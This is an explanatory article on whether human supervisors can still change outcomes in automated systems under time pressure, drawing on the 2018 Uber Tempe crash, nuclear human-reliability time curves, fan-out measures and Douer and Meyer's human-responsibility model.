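# How far human intervention still changes outcomes in automated systems under time pressure

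## When a human intervention changes the outcome

Many automated systems have a human supervisor whose job is to correct them. Pilots monitor autopilots, operators monitor chemical plants, safety drivers monitor self-driving cars, and officials check a computer's decisions before they take effect. Engineers and lawmakers rely on these people as a safeguard. An intervention is any human act that stops, corrects or replaces what the automated system is doing, and an override is an intervention that replaces the system's decision with the person's own. Whether an intervention still changes the result is least certain when time is short, when the situation is unclear and when much is at stake.

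A human intervention can come too late to change the outcome, as it did in a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit was travelling at about 44 mph, with its automated driving system in control and one operator at the wheel. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its classification of her changed between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and it did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator was looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact, began to steer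 0.02 seconds before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The pedestrian died. The operator's steering switched off the automation, but as far as anyone can tell, the collision would have been the same if she had not intervened.

### Approving and monitoring

The operator's job was a form of supervisory control, in which a machine does the moment-to-moment work while a person starts it, watches it and steps in when necessary. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) illustrates the idea with parking. A driver parking by hand judges the situation and adjusts the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With automatic parking, she picks the space, starts the manoeuvre and watches. If a group of preschoolers walks up, she can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree,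 she can take the wheel or, for this occasion only, change the distance at which the car reverses direction. Pausing is an intervention but not an override, since the machine's plan resumes unchanged, while taking the wheel is both.

Supervisory arrangements also differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a person a gate if the process cannot produce a result without her (commonly "human in the loop"), and a switch if it runs by default and she can only redirect it ("human on the loop"). One influential scale of automation places the two arrangements a single step apart. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto. If the person is too slow, the computer that needs approval does nothing, while the computer that allows a veto goes ahead. Requiring approval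 therefore suits cases where the danger lies in the machine's action, and allowing a veto suits cases where it lies in delay.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver before changing lanes, chooses its route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it. The driver can influence the emergency braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

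In Tempe, the operator could switch the automated system on or off during ordinary driving, but Uber's engineers relied on her more in emergencies. When the system detected a hazard that required hard braking, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. It did not alert her when this delay began.

### Where the seconds go

For an intervention to work, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand the problem, decide what to do and do it, and then the machine has to respond. Each step uses some of the available time, which runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment when an action can still change the outcome. Driving researchers call this period the time budget.

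However alert the driver is, a car still takes time to stop. At 44 mph, the Uber car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped short of the woman by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site, or within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection. The agency rounds this to between two and four seconds to detect her and begin to respond. There is a range because it is debatable when a driver could first have noticed her. Drivers in a curve do not usually scan beyond their own lane, so even an attentive one might have missed her when the radar first picked her up. The last moment at which braking would have helped is also debatable, since braking too late to prevent a collision can still make it less severe.

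Noticing a problem depends on where the person is looking and whether an alarm sounds. In the Tempe crash, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Understanding the problem takes longer than noticing it, especially for someone who has not been following events. Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who ran industrial plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

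An operator deciding whether to intervene has to judge whether the machine is about to deal with the problem itself, which an ordinary driver never has to do. Uber expected its operators to step in when a collision was truly imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something. Waiting to tell the two apart uses up some of the few seconds available to act. The company's rules told operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. The Tempe operator began steering about a second after looking up and reached the brake after about 1.7 seconds.

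In models of whether a person can act in time, the time required is the total time these links take, and the time margin is the time available minus the time required. In Tempe, an attentive driver would probably have had some margin, but the operator had none left by the time she looked up.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

The intervention effect is the difference between the outcome when a human can intervene and the outcome when they cannot, all else equal. Only one of these outcomes happens in any single event, so calculating the effect requires estimating the other.

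The estimates for the Tempe crash are unusually good, and they show that the outcome "without the human" depends on which automated systems are running. Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its standard emergency braking would have done with no response from the driver. Across 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so the real figure may be worse. Volvo's braking was off that night because it shut down whenever Uber's system was driving. Removing the operator from the car as it was would not have changed the crash, but if Volvo's braking had been on, the pedestrian would probably have lived even without an operator.

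The two firms had technical reasons for the shutdown, since the radars shared frequencies and the brakes could not rank two sets of commands. But the one-second delay in Uber's own system rested partly on the expectation that a person would act. A supervisor can therefore affect the outcome without doing anything, if engineers leave out a protection because she is there.

Interventions leave records that can be counted, but the count doesn't show whether they changed the outcome. On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later and soon switched it back on. A tally for the trip would show two takeovers, one apparently routine and one useless. In another incident from Uber's testing, an operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, and hit a parked car. The takeover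 may have prevented something much worse, but it doesn't prove that by itself. A low count is also ambiguous, because it can result from a machine that rarely errs or a supervisor who rarely looks. A supervisor who watches closely and rightly leaves a good decision alone adds nothing to the count, even though, as Baum and Laux point out, she would have stopped a bad one.

Human intervention can also make the outcome worse. Bainbridge described a plant operator whose skills have faded and who makes the process swing around its target when he takes over. He cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from his own misjudged corrections, and he has to make further corrections to undo his mistakes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that people overseeing AI systems can likewise add errors and biases. In their definition, they judge oversight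 by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, which leaves open the possibility that oversight makes harm more likely or more severe.

### What monitoring does to the person

Automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose software adjusted the stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down without warning. Pilots had little training on the software and could see little of how it worked, and they hesitated or struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS attributes this partly to overreliance on automation, but it describes pilots who had come to distrust the system, and that account fits surprise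 at least as well. A surprised operator loses time at the second link of the chain, because she knows that something is wrong but has to work out what the machine is doing before she can counter it.

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who only monitor a system lose awareness and skill, which makes them slower and worse when they must act. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it under that name in 1995, but the classic argument is Bainbridge's. She wrote that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something unusual goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, but manual skill fades without use, and so does the ability to recall how the process behaves. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half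 an hour on a display where very little happens.

Adding an alarm does not remove the need for monitoring, because someone must still notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does little to keep them attentive, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can even leave operators less time to intervene, because it compensates for a developing fault until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

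The Tempe crash supports part of this argument. The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning too little attention to a system that seldom fails. She had been looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. But the half-hour limit on vigilance does not explain the crash, because the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes since the last takeover and a video had been playing for the whole trip.

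Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it. It affects even people who are paying attention to the case. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. More time would not necessarily help, since a person who has accepted the machine's answer has no reason to use the extra time.

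### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions a person must meet to reduce risk effectively. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would help. Self-control is the ability to choose any available action and follow it through. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

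The Tempe operator had causal power for most of the approach, since the wheel and brakes worked, but she lacked epistemic access because she was not watching the road. It is harder to say whether the deeper fault lay in her intentions or her self-control. Streaming a television show at work suggests a fault in her intentions. But Sterz and colleagues also hold that if a monitoring job is so dull that a normal person cannot help drifting off, self-control fails, and so does the oversight. Uber later addressed both possibilities by adding a second person in the car, a camera that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds, and a compulsory break after two hours. The alert 0.2 seconds before impact came close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a control that only seems to let the person change something.

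The four conditions describe a person's capacity, which is different from the intervention effect. Someone can meet all four and change nothing because the machine makes no mistakes, or meet them poorly and still prevent a bad outcome by luck.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, including this one, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

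### Less time, more uncertainty, higher stakes

People often speak of "pressure" as if it were one thing, but time, uncertainty and stakes can push in different directions.

Having less time mostly weakens human intervention. Sterz and colleagues note that a few seconds may be too short for a person to learn what she needs to know, and that if she can override the system for only a split second, she also loses causal power. Practice can reduce some of these effects. Bainbridge thought operators could "buy time" with responses drilled on a realistic simulator, and Sterz and colleagues still count hitting a stop button by reflex as self-control. But Bainbridge saw no useful role for the operator in failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. In her view, a plant where these can happen needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and should not be built if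 such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

A person who cannot tell whether the machine is wrong will either defer to it or override it at random. Intervention can help most when the machine cannot interpret a situation but the person can. This was the case in Tempe, where the software never reached a stable classification of what it was tracking, but the street was lit and nothing blocked the view. However, automated systems are often bad at detecting their own limits, as the EDPS points out, so they may not hand over control when they should.

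Higher stakes make each successful correction more valuable and may make people more attentive. They can also make an operator reluctant to act for fear that the machine will turn out to have been right, particularly if she has to file a report on every override. High stakes can also rule out shutting the system down, which does little harm in some plants but is impossible for an aircraft in flight. In a real emergency all three pressures tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell from accidents alone which of them caused the person to fail.

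Time is the easiest of the three to measure. Plotting the intervention effect against the time available gives an effect curve. The simplest guess is that the curve stays at zero until there is just enough time to complete the chain, and then climbs. It may instead dip below zero before it rises, because a rushed correction can do harm, and it may level off early if the person trusts a wrong answer no matter how long they have to think.

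## Models of whether a person can act in time

Response times vary between people and from day to day in the same person, so the effect curve is not a step, and a model has to give the probability that someone acts within the time available. The oldest quantitative method for this is human reliability analysis, which nuclear engineers use to identify the human failures that could contribute to an accident and estimate how likely each is. Some of the actions they study correct an automatic system, such as when an operator sees that no water is flowing from a backup pump and starts it by hand.

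### Timing a control-room action

*Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (NUREG-1921, 2012) sets out how to calculate the time available for an action and the time required. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, published it with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Analysts measure the time from the event, usually an emergency shutdown of the reactor, to the point when the action would no longer help, for example because the core is already damaged. They then subtract the delay before the crew acknowledges a cue, such as an alarm or a step in a written procedure, to get the time available. The time required includes any walk to the equipment.

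Suppose the window is six hours, the cue comes after 90 minutes, and the crew has to set a valve by hand. The time available is four and a half hours. The quickest crews might set the valve in 15 to 20 minutes, but if some need 35, the analyst should use 35. That leaves a time margin of 3 hours 55 minutes, which EPRI/NRC expresses as a percentage of the time required, here about 670 percent.

If the time required exceeds the time available, analysts set the probability of failure to 1. They do the same if there are too few people, if the fire has destroyed every instrument that could have provided a cue, or if nobody can reach the valve. They estimate a probability of success only for actions that pass all these checks. When the two times are close, a small change in either estimate can make a feasible action impossible, so EPRI/NRC tells analysts to collect a range of times and not just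 an average.

### When a plant may rely on its operators

Plant designers have to decide whether they can leave an action to the operator. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set minimum response times for these actions. If an accident left less time than the minimum, the operator could still act, but designers could not count on that in the safety analysis and had to automate the action or change the system. This rule resembles Bainbridge's 1983 argument about failures that develop within seconds.

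The standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, has changed since then. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, the standard's working group reviewed newer industry data to see whether the times, or the philosophy behind them, needed revision. The next edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), calculated separate intervals for diagnosis and for the operator's action, and listed the use of performance data among its exceptions. The society reaffirmed that edition three times, most recently in 2017, and then replaced it.

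The current version is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), reaffirmed in October 2024. It covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking time requirements, rather than specifying them as the 1994 edition did. This makes what a plant can demonstrate about its own crews more important.

NUREG-1921, by contrast, is guidance. The Commission's binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. The final report of July 2012 remains the main document, and EPRI/NRC (2020) is the first of two supplements on fires that force the crew to abandon the main control room.

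A minimum time is convenient for a designer because it gives a yes-or-no answer, but it does not show how much is lost when the time available shrinks from ten minutes to eight.

### Time-reliability curves

A time-reliability curve shows the probability that a crew has still not responded as time passes. It starts near 1 and falls towards zero. The human cognitive reliability (HCR) model, developed in the 1980s, applies one family of curves to many tasks by dividing the elapsed time by the crew's median response time. A crew that takes ten minutes on a task with a five-minute median is then at the same point on the curve as one that takes two hours on a task with a one-hour median. In the original model, the curve's shape depended on whether the task required a practised skill, a known rule or fresh reasoning.

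The later version that EPRI/NRC uses, HCR/ORE, draws on experiments with operators and assumes that response times are lognormal. This means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The times themselves are skewed: nobody can respond in less than no time, but a few people take very long. If the median time required is m and the standard deviation of the logarithms is s, the probability of acting within a window w is:

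Φ(ln(w/m)/s)

In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. When the window equals the median, the logarithm is zero and the probability is one half.

Suppose a person's median time is 2.5 seconds and s = 0.5. For a 5-second window, ln(5/2.5) is 0.69, and dividing by 0.5 gives 1.39. Since 92 percent of the bell curve lies below that value, the person has a 92 percent chance of acting in time. For a 1.25-second window, the result is −1.39 and the chance is 8 percent.

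The mean time in this example is 2.8 seconds, longer than the median because a few slow responses pull it up. If a designer allowed only 2.8 seconds, about 40 percent of interventions would come too late. One response in twenty would take more than 5.7 seconds, and one in a hundred more than 8. The mean also does not show how spread out the times are. The table compares the example with a second case that has the same mean but a lower median and twice the value of s.

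| Time available | m = 2.5 s, s = 0.5 | m = 1.72 s, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 seconds | 8% | 38% |
| 2.5 seconds | 50% | 65% |
| 5 seconds | 92% | 86% |

The second group does far better when time is very short and somewhat worse when there is plenty, and an average response time would not distinguish the two groups.

The curve also shows when losing time matters most. In the first case, cutting half a second from a 5-second window lowers the probability of acting in time from 92 to 88 percent. The same cut from a 2.5-second window lowers it from 50 to 33 percent. At 1.25 seconds, the drop is only about 7 percentage points because the probability is already low. A small cut of fixed length lowers the probability most when the window is about 1.9 seconds, slightly below the median. A small proportional cut, such as 10 percent of the available time, lowers it most at the median. A one-second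 delay like the one in Uber's braking software can therefore make little difference or greatly reduce the chance of acting in time, depending on how much time was left.

In nuclear plants, s depends on how the task is set up. EPRI/NRC distinguishes three cases, with these average values for pressurised-water reactors, the most common type:

- The crew responds as soon as it gets the cue, such as a procedure step to check a pump and start it (0.57).
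- The crew gets an early warning but must wait until, say, a water level has fallen to a set point (0.38).
- The crew has to find and fix the problem before the plant reaches such a limit (0.77).

It makes sense that crews' response times vary least when plant indications show them when to act, and most when they have to diagnose the problem against a deadline. If the time available is twice the median response time, a crew with s = 0.38 would be too late about 3 percent of the time, and a crew with s = 0.77 about 18 percent.

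### One person, several machines

So far we have assumed that the person can respond as soon as the cue appears. Someone who supervises several machines may be busy with another one at that moment, which leaves less time to respond.

Robotics researchers have studied whether a person can act in time by asking how many vehicles one operator can handle. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) review the measures used in this research in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*. One common definition of neglect tolerance is how long a machine can run without a human. Interaction effort is the time a person must spend on the machine. Robot attention demand is the fraction of the task time that a person must spend on it, and the inverse, fan-out, is the number of similar machines one person can run. If each drone flies for 60 seconds unattended and then needs 10 seconds of attention,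 it takes up one seventh of the operator's time, so the fan-out is seven.

That figure is an upper limit. It assumes that the drones ask for help in turn, and it leaves the operator with no spare time at all. Jacob Crandall's work on fan-out used neglect and interaction times in this way, and Mary Cummings and her colleagues added waiting time. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she has not yet noticed that it needs her. Their formula treats waiting as if it lengthened each interaction:

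fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

With 10 seconds of waiting per interaction, the operator's capacity in the example falls from seven drones to four. But these numbers are hard to transfer between studies. Damacharla and colleagues point out that researchers interpret neglect tolerance in several ways. Some mean the time until performance drops below what they expect, and others mean idle time.

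Fan-out is also an average, so it does not show whether a supervisor can handle several alarms at once. Suppose two machines raise an alarm together, each with a 5-second window, and the supervisor deals with them one after the other. If her times follow the 2.5-second example and are independent, she has a 92 percent chance of being in time for the first machine and about a 44 percent chance for the second. A common cause, such as a lost radio link or a software fault, can make many machines need help at once, even when the average workload seems manageable.

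Control rooms have the same problem. EPRI/NRC warns against counting one person twice, for instance as both a fire brigade member and the operator who must work a valve during the same fire. If the crew must first go through a fire procedure, analysts typically add about 30 minutes to the delay before the ordinary emergency actions begin.

### What the curve leaves out

The formula uses one median for every window, so it implies that people work at the same pace whether they have three seconds or thirty. That is doubtful, because people who can see that time is short may hurry, and people with plenty of time may use it to check. A curve measured under relaxed conditions would then underestimate the chance of acting in time in short windows. But a short window often comes with more alarms and more work, which slow people down. EPRI/NRC adjusts the inputs for particular causes of delay. For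 an action outside the control room, it recommends adding at least 10 minutes as a first estimate, since the fire may force a detour. These adjustments make the times more realistic, but they do not show how the crew's pace changes as the deadline approaches. Measured takeover times are a better test, because experimenters can vary the time budget while keeping the rest of the task the same.

A crew can act in time and still make the wrong decision. The HCR/ORE formula gives only the probability that a crew which makes the right decision makes it too late. This probability becomes tiny when there is plenty of time. With a window ten times the median response time and s = 0.57, it is about 3 in 100,000, which is too low to be a believable failure rate for people reading instruments and following procedures. EPRI/NRC therefore has analysts consider a second method, built from decision trees,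 which covers errors such as misreading an instrument or missing a step in a procedure. If a fire has damaged some of the instruments, this method gives a failure probability of 5 percent for a crew trained for that situation and 50 percent for an untrained crew, before any allowance for someone catching the mistake. Extra time lowers these figures only if someone uses it to check.

People can also make mistakes in the action itself. In one worked example, an operator has to close a valve outside the control room. The basic probability that he skips the step or does it wrongly is 0.56 percent, and high stress multiplies this by five, to 2.8 percent. A later step, which checks the pumps and the flow, could reveal the error, and accounting for this lowers the probability to 0.25 percent. Analysts may count such a recovery only if there is time to go back and correct the error, so a longer window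 can help even after the operator has acted.

Some errors make a healthy system worse. For example, a false high-temperature alarm can lead an operator to shut down a pump that is working properly, and responding quickly does not help in that case. EPRI's method assumes that the mistake has occurred and estimates the chance of undoing it, so it cannot estimate how often such mistakes happen. A time-reliability curve cannot serve as an effect curve by itself, because it counts a mistaken override made in time like any other response.

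Third, HCR/ORE assumes that the window is a known constant, which analysts usually take from calculations of heat and water flow in the plant. If the window is instead lognormal and independent of the person's response time, the formula still holds with s replaced by the square root of s² + u², where u is the standard deviation of the window's logarithm. With u = 0.5, the chance of acting within a nominal 5 seconds falls from 92 to 84 percent. The chance doesn't change when the nominal window equals the median response time, and it rises when the nominal window is shorter, because the real window is sometimes longer than expected.

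Outside a power plant the uncertainty can be much larger. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds. The driver in the illustration would have a 33 percent chance of acting in time with two seconds and an 83 percent chance with four. The supervisor may not know how much time she has either, and if she thinks she has ten seconds, she can reasonably take four of them to make sure before acting.

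### How well simulator data fit

Dolby (1990), in *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model*, timed operators on a full-scale nuclear plant simulator after abnormal events and found that the times agreed with the model's basic framework. But the results were very sensitive to the type of behaviour the analyst assigned to the task. That choice is a matter of judgement, so two competent analysts could predict quite different failure rates from the same measured times.

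Dolby also questioned the methods for estimating the median, especially when analysts apply simulator times to a real plant. Operators judged that they behaved differently in the two settings. In a simulator they know a fault is coming, so they may notice it sooner than on an ordinary night shift. If analysts had underestimated the median by one second in the 2.5-second example, the true chance of acting within 5 seconds would be 76 percent instead of 92 percent.

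The spread is uncertain too. For pressurised-water reactors, EPRI/NRC gives an average s of 0.38 for actions that begin only once a set point is reached, with lower and upper bounds of 0.07 and 0.69. With twice the median time available, a crew at the lower bound would almost never be late, while one at the upper bound would be late about 16 percent of the time. Time pressure matters most for actions that must come before a limit is reached, but the original data for these reactors contain only one value for such actions, and EPRI/NRC advises analysts to use its deliberately conservative figures with caution.

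Researchers are trying to fill such gaps with cheaper experiments. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* examines how long people take to do elementary tasks on simplified plant simulators, so that computer models can add up these times as an accident unfolds. Analysts would then rely less on a single overall median that they choose themselves. The nuclear data still come mostly from trained crews who follow written procedures over minutes or hours. These data support using a skewed curve, but estimating the median and spread for a driver with five seconds to act requires data from drivers.

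## Measures of how much the person adds to the result

A person can respond in time and still be wrong, so the rate of timely responses is not enough to measure her contribution. The most direct measure is a count of the results she improves and the results she makes worse. Another measure, from information theory, is how much of the system's behaviour comes from her rather than the machine. These two measures can give opposite assessments of her contribution.

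### Errors corrected and good decisions spoiled

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. Its supervisor can help by overriding some of those 20, and she can do harm by overriding some of the 980 that were right. The net effect of her overrides is:

net effect = (errors corrected × cost of an error) − (good decisions spoiled × cost of spoiling one)

Suppose every mistake counts equally and the person makes 26 overrides, with or without time pressure. With ample time, she corrects 16 errors and spoils 10 good decisions, a net gain of 6. Under time pressure, she corrects 6 errors and spoils 20 good decisions, a net loss of 14, so 34 decisions end up wrong instead of the 20 that would have been wrong without her overrides.

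The two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. An unnecessary stop on an empty road delays the car by a few seconds, while failing to detect a pedestrian can kill someone. If an error does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a spoiled decision, the supervisor is worth having even under pressure, because her six corrections prevent more harm than the 20 decisions she spoils cause.

The result also depends on how accurate the machine is. With ample time, the supervisor catches 80 percent of the errors and wrongly overrides about 1 percent of the good decisions. If engineers improve the machine until it makes 5 errors in 1,000 decisions, and she works as before, she will correct 4 errors and spoil about 10 good decisions. Her net effect falls from +6 to −6. Her corrections and wrong overrides balance when the machine makes about 13 errors in 1,000 decisions.

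This count equals the intervention effect only if the machine would have made the same decisions without the person. It leaves out the harm from any design choice that relies on her, such as Uber's braking delay.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) defines a related quantity called blameworthiness. It is the increase in the probability of a bad outcome under one way of making decisions compared with a reference, reduced if the change also saved money or effort. Qi and colleagues use a person who decides everything alone as the reference, which shows the effect of adding the machine. Measuring the effect of adding the person requires the machine alone as the reference. By that measure, the supervisor under pressure scores 1.4 percentage points, since errors rise from 2 to 3.4 percent. With ample time she scores zero, because the definition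 sets every improvement to zero. This suits a dispute about blame, but it leaves out the errors she prevented.

### The human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the share of variation in a system's output that the automation does not determine. They call this comparative human responsibility, written Resp(Z), or more plainly, the human share. Responsibility here means causal responsibility, not blame.

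The calculation uses entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone has seen it. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A fair coin carries one bit whichever way it lands, and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about ten. Entropy is the average surprise:

H = sum over all outcomes of p × log₂(1/p)

If a machine flags 20 percent of cases, a flag carries 2.32 bits and the absence of a flag carries 0.32 bits. The entropy is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or 0.72 bits. If the machine flagged every case, the entropy would be zero, because anyone could predict its output.

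Now let Y be the machine's decision and Z the final result. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who already knows Y. If the person always accepts the machine's decision, no uncertainty remains. If she ignores the machine and decides on unrelated grounds, knowing Y is no help and all of H(Z) remains. The human share is the ratio of the two:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The measure runs from 0, when the machine fully determines the result, to 1, when the result does not depend on the machine. In the general version, Douer and Meyer condition on everything the automation measures, infers and selects. For a system that gives the person only a yes or no, this version reduces to the formula above.

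### An operator who may overrule a weapon

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that finds objects, classifies each as a target or as something that resembles one, and leaves the final decision to an operator. One object in five is a target. The machine and the operator each observe a different property of the object, such as its radar signature and its appearance. For each property, the readings for targets and non-targets form two overlapping bell curves. Detection sensitivity is the distance between the centres of these curves in standard deviations. At 0 an observer can only guess, and at 3 the curves overlap little.

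The model assumes an ideal operator, who knows how reliable the machine is and combines its output optimally with her own reading. She needs only weak evidence of her own to engage when the machine reports a target, but strong evidence when it reports none.

The person's share of the result depends mainly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to her own. Her share falls below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the machine's sensitivity is less than a third of hers, she determines almost everything. When the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40 to 60 percent if both are good and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor, because she has little reason to change her mind when the machine is poor.

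The shares are low because the operator seldom has good reason to disagree with the machine, although she can always engage or abort regardless of its recommendation. If two observers with independent readings pool them perfectly, the square of their joint sensitivity equals the sum of the squares of their individual sensitivities. An operator with a sensitivity of 1 can therefore raise sensitivity from the machine's 3 to at most 3.16.

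Suppose, under the same assumptions, that the machine has a sensitivity of 2 and the operator has a sensitivity of 1. She stops about 8 percent of the attacks that the machine proposes and orders an attack on just under 1 percent of the objects that it rejects. Out of 1,000 objects, she corrects about 14 classifications and spoils about 8, so the number of errors falls from roughly 115 to 109. Douer and Meyer's example gives missing a target one and a half times the weight of attacking a non-target, although anyone worried about civilians would probably give more weight to the second error. Her interventions account for just under a fifth of the variation in the result, but with those weights they reduce the total loss by only about 4 percent, a small part of the possible improvement.

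The operator's share can rise when her priorities differ from the machine's. When the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, her share is normally below 10 percent. But it rises to between 40 and 50 percent if her threshold for attacking is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's, because she follows the machine less when it was set up to serve different priorities. Whether this improves the results depends on whose priorities are right, which the share does not measure.

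### A control room with a share of zero

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. Sensors report when one of its 30 milk containers is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush the container with cleaning fluid. About once a month, an electrical fault makes a sensor report that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator flushes that container, he ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. He can climb a ladder to check first, but this takes 15 minutes, and the delay costs 750 shekels if the alert was right.

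The operators estimated that about 90 percent of the time they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. The alerts are right 99.975 percent of the time. Even when the operator thinks a container still holds milk, the alert is right in about 99.8 percent of cases. The cheapest policy is therefore to obey every alert, and an operator who does so has a share of zero. Douer and colleagues calculated this for an ideal operator and did not measure how often real operators obeyed the alerts.

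The factory gets about 3,900 alerts a month. By their figures, an operator who checked whenever his memory disagreed with the sensor would catch nine in ten false alerts and save about 4,500 shekels a month, but he would also make nearly 390 needless trips up the ladder, at a cost of about 290,000 shekels. The factory does better if he skips these checks, even though his share in the result is then zero.

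However, using a single figure of 90 percent assumes that all memories are equally reliable. A full container lasts four hours on average, so an operator who filled one half an hour ago has much stronger evidence than one who vaguely recalls filling it earlier in the day. A check is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13 percent. An operator who checked only in such cases would hardly ever question the sensor, so his share would be almost zero, but his net effect would be positive.

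Douer and colleagues also asked five members of staff about an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the man in the story bore little responsibility, while the other four, including the shift supervisor and the chief financial officer, held him fully or almost fully responsible. The researchers call these answers anecdotal, but the answers suggest that people can blame an operator for a loss he had no good reason to prevent.

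### Influence without improvement

The human share measures a person's influence on the result, whether or not that influence improves it. Suppose a machine flags 20 percent of cases, and a person who knows nothing about the cases reverses 5 percent of its decisions at random. Someone who knows the machine's decision still has 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the result. After the reversals, 23 percent of cases are flagged, so the results have an entropy of 0.78 bits. The human share is the ratio of these two figures, about 0.37.

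The table compares her with other supervisors of the same machine, which makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. In the last three rows, half of the overrides remove a flag and half add one.

| Supervisor | Overrides | Human share | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every decision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses 5% at random | 50 | 0.37 | −48 |
| Corrects all 20 errors and spoils nothing | 20 | 0.19 | +20 |
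| Has ample time (corrects 16, spoils 10) | 26 | 0.23 | +6 |
| Works under pressure (corrects 6, spoils 20) | 26 | 0.23 | −14 |

The perfect supervisor's share is half the random supervisor's, and the share is the same with ample time as under time pressure. Douer and Meyer's weapon example assumes a rational operator, who would not override at random. But anyone who calculates the share from records of real people, as researchers have done in laboratory tests of the model, will count their random decisions together with their skilled ones.

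Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile". They expect that, as machines improve, people will have to choose between letting systems run without humans and limiting how autonomous the systems become. Keeping a person alongside a capable machine as a compromise may satisfy a regulation without affecting the results. They add that people who contribute very little may lose motivation or interfere more than they should in order to feel involved.

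A rare correction may matter far more than its share of the variation. Imagine that the weapon proposes 200 attacks among 1,000 objects, and the operator approves all but one, which would have hit a bus full of civilians. Her share of the variation is about 0.013, because entropy depends on how often outcomes occur, not on how much harm they do. The share is also an average over all the conditions in which the system works, and Douer and Meyer assume that these conditions stay statistically the same. A machine that is three times as sensitive as its operator on ordinary days may be worse than she is in a situation its designers did not foresee.

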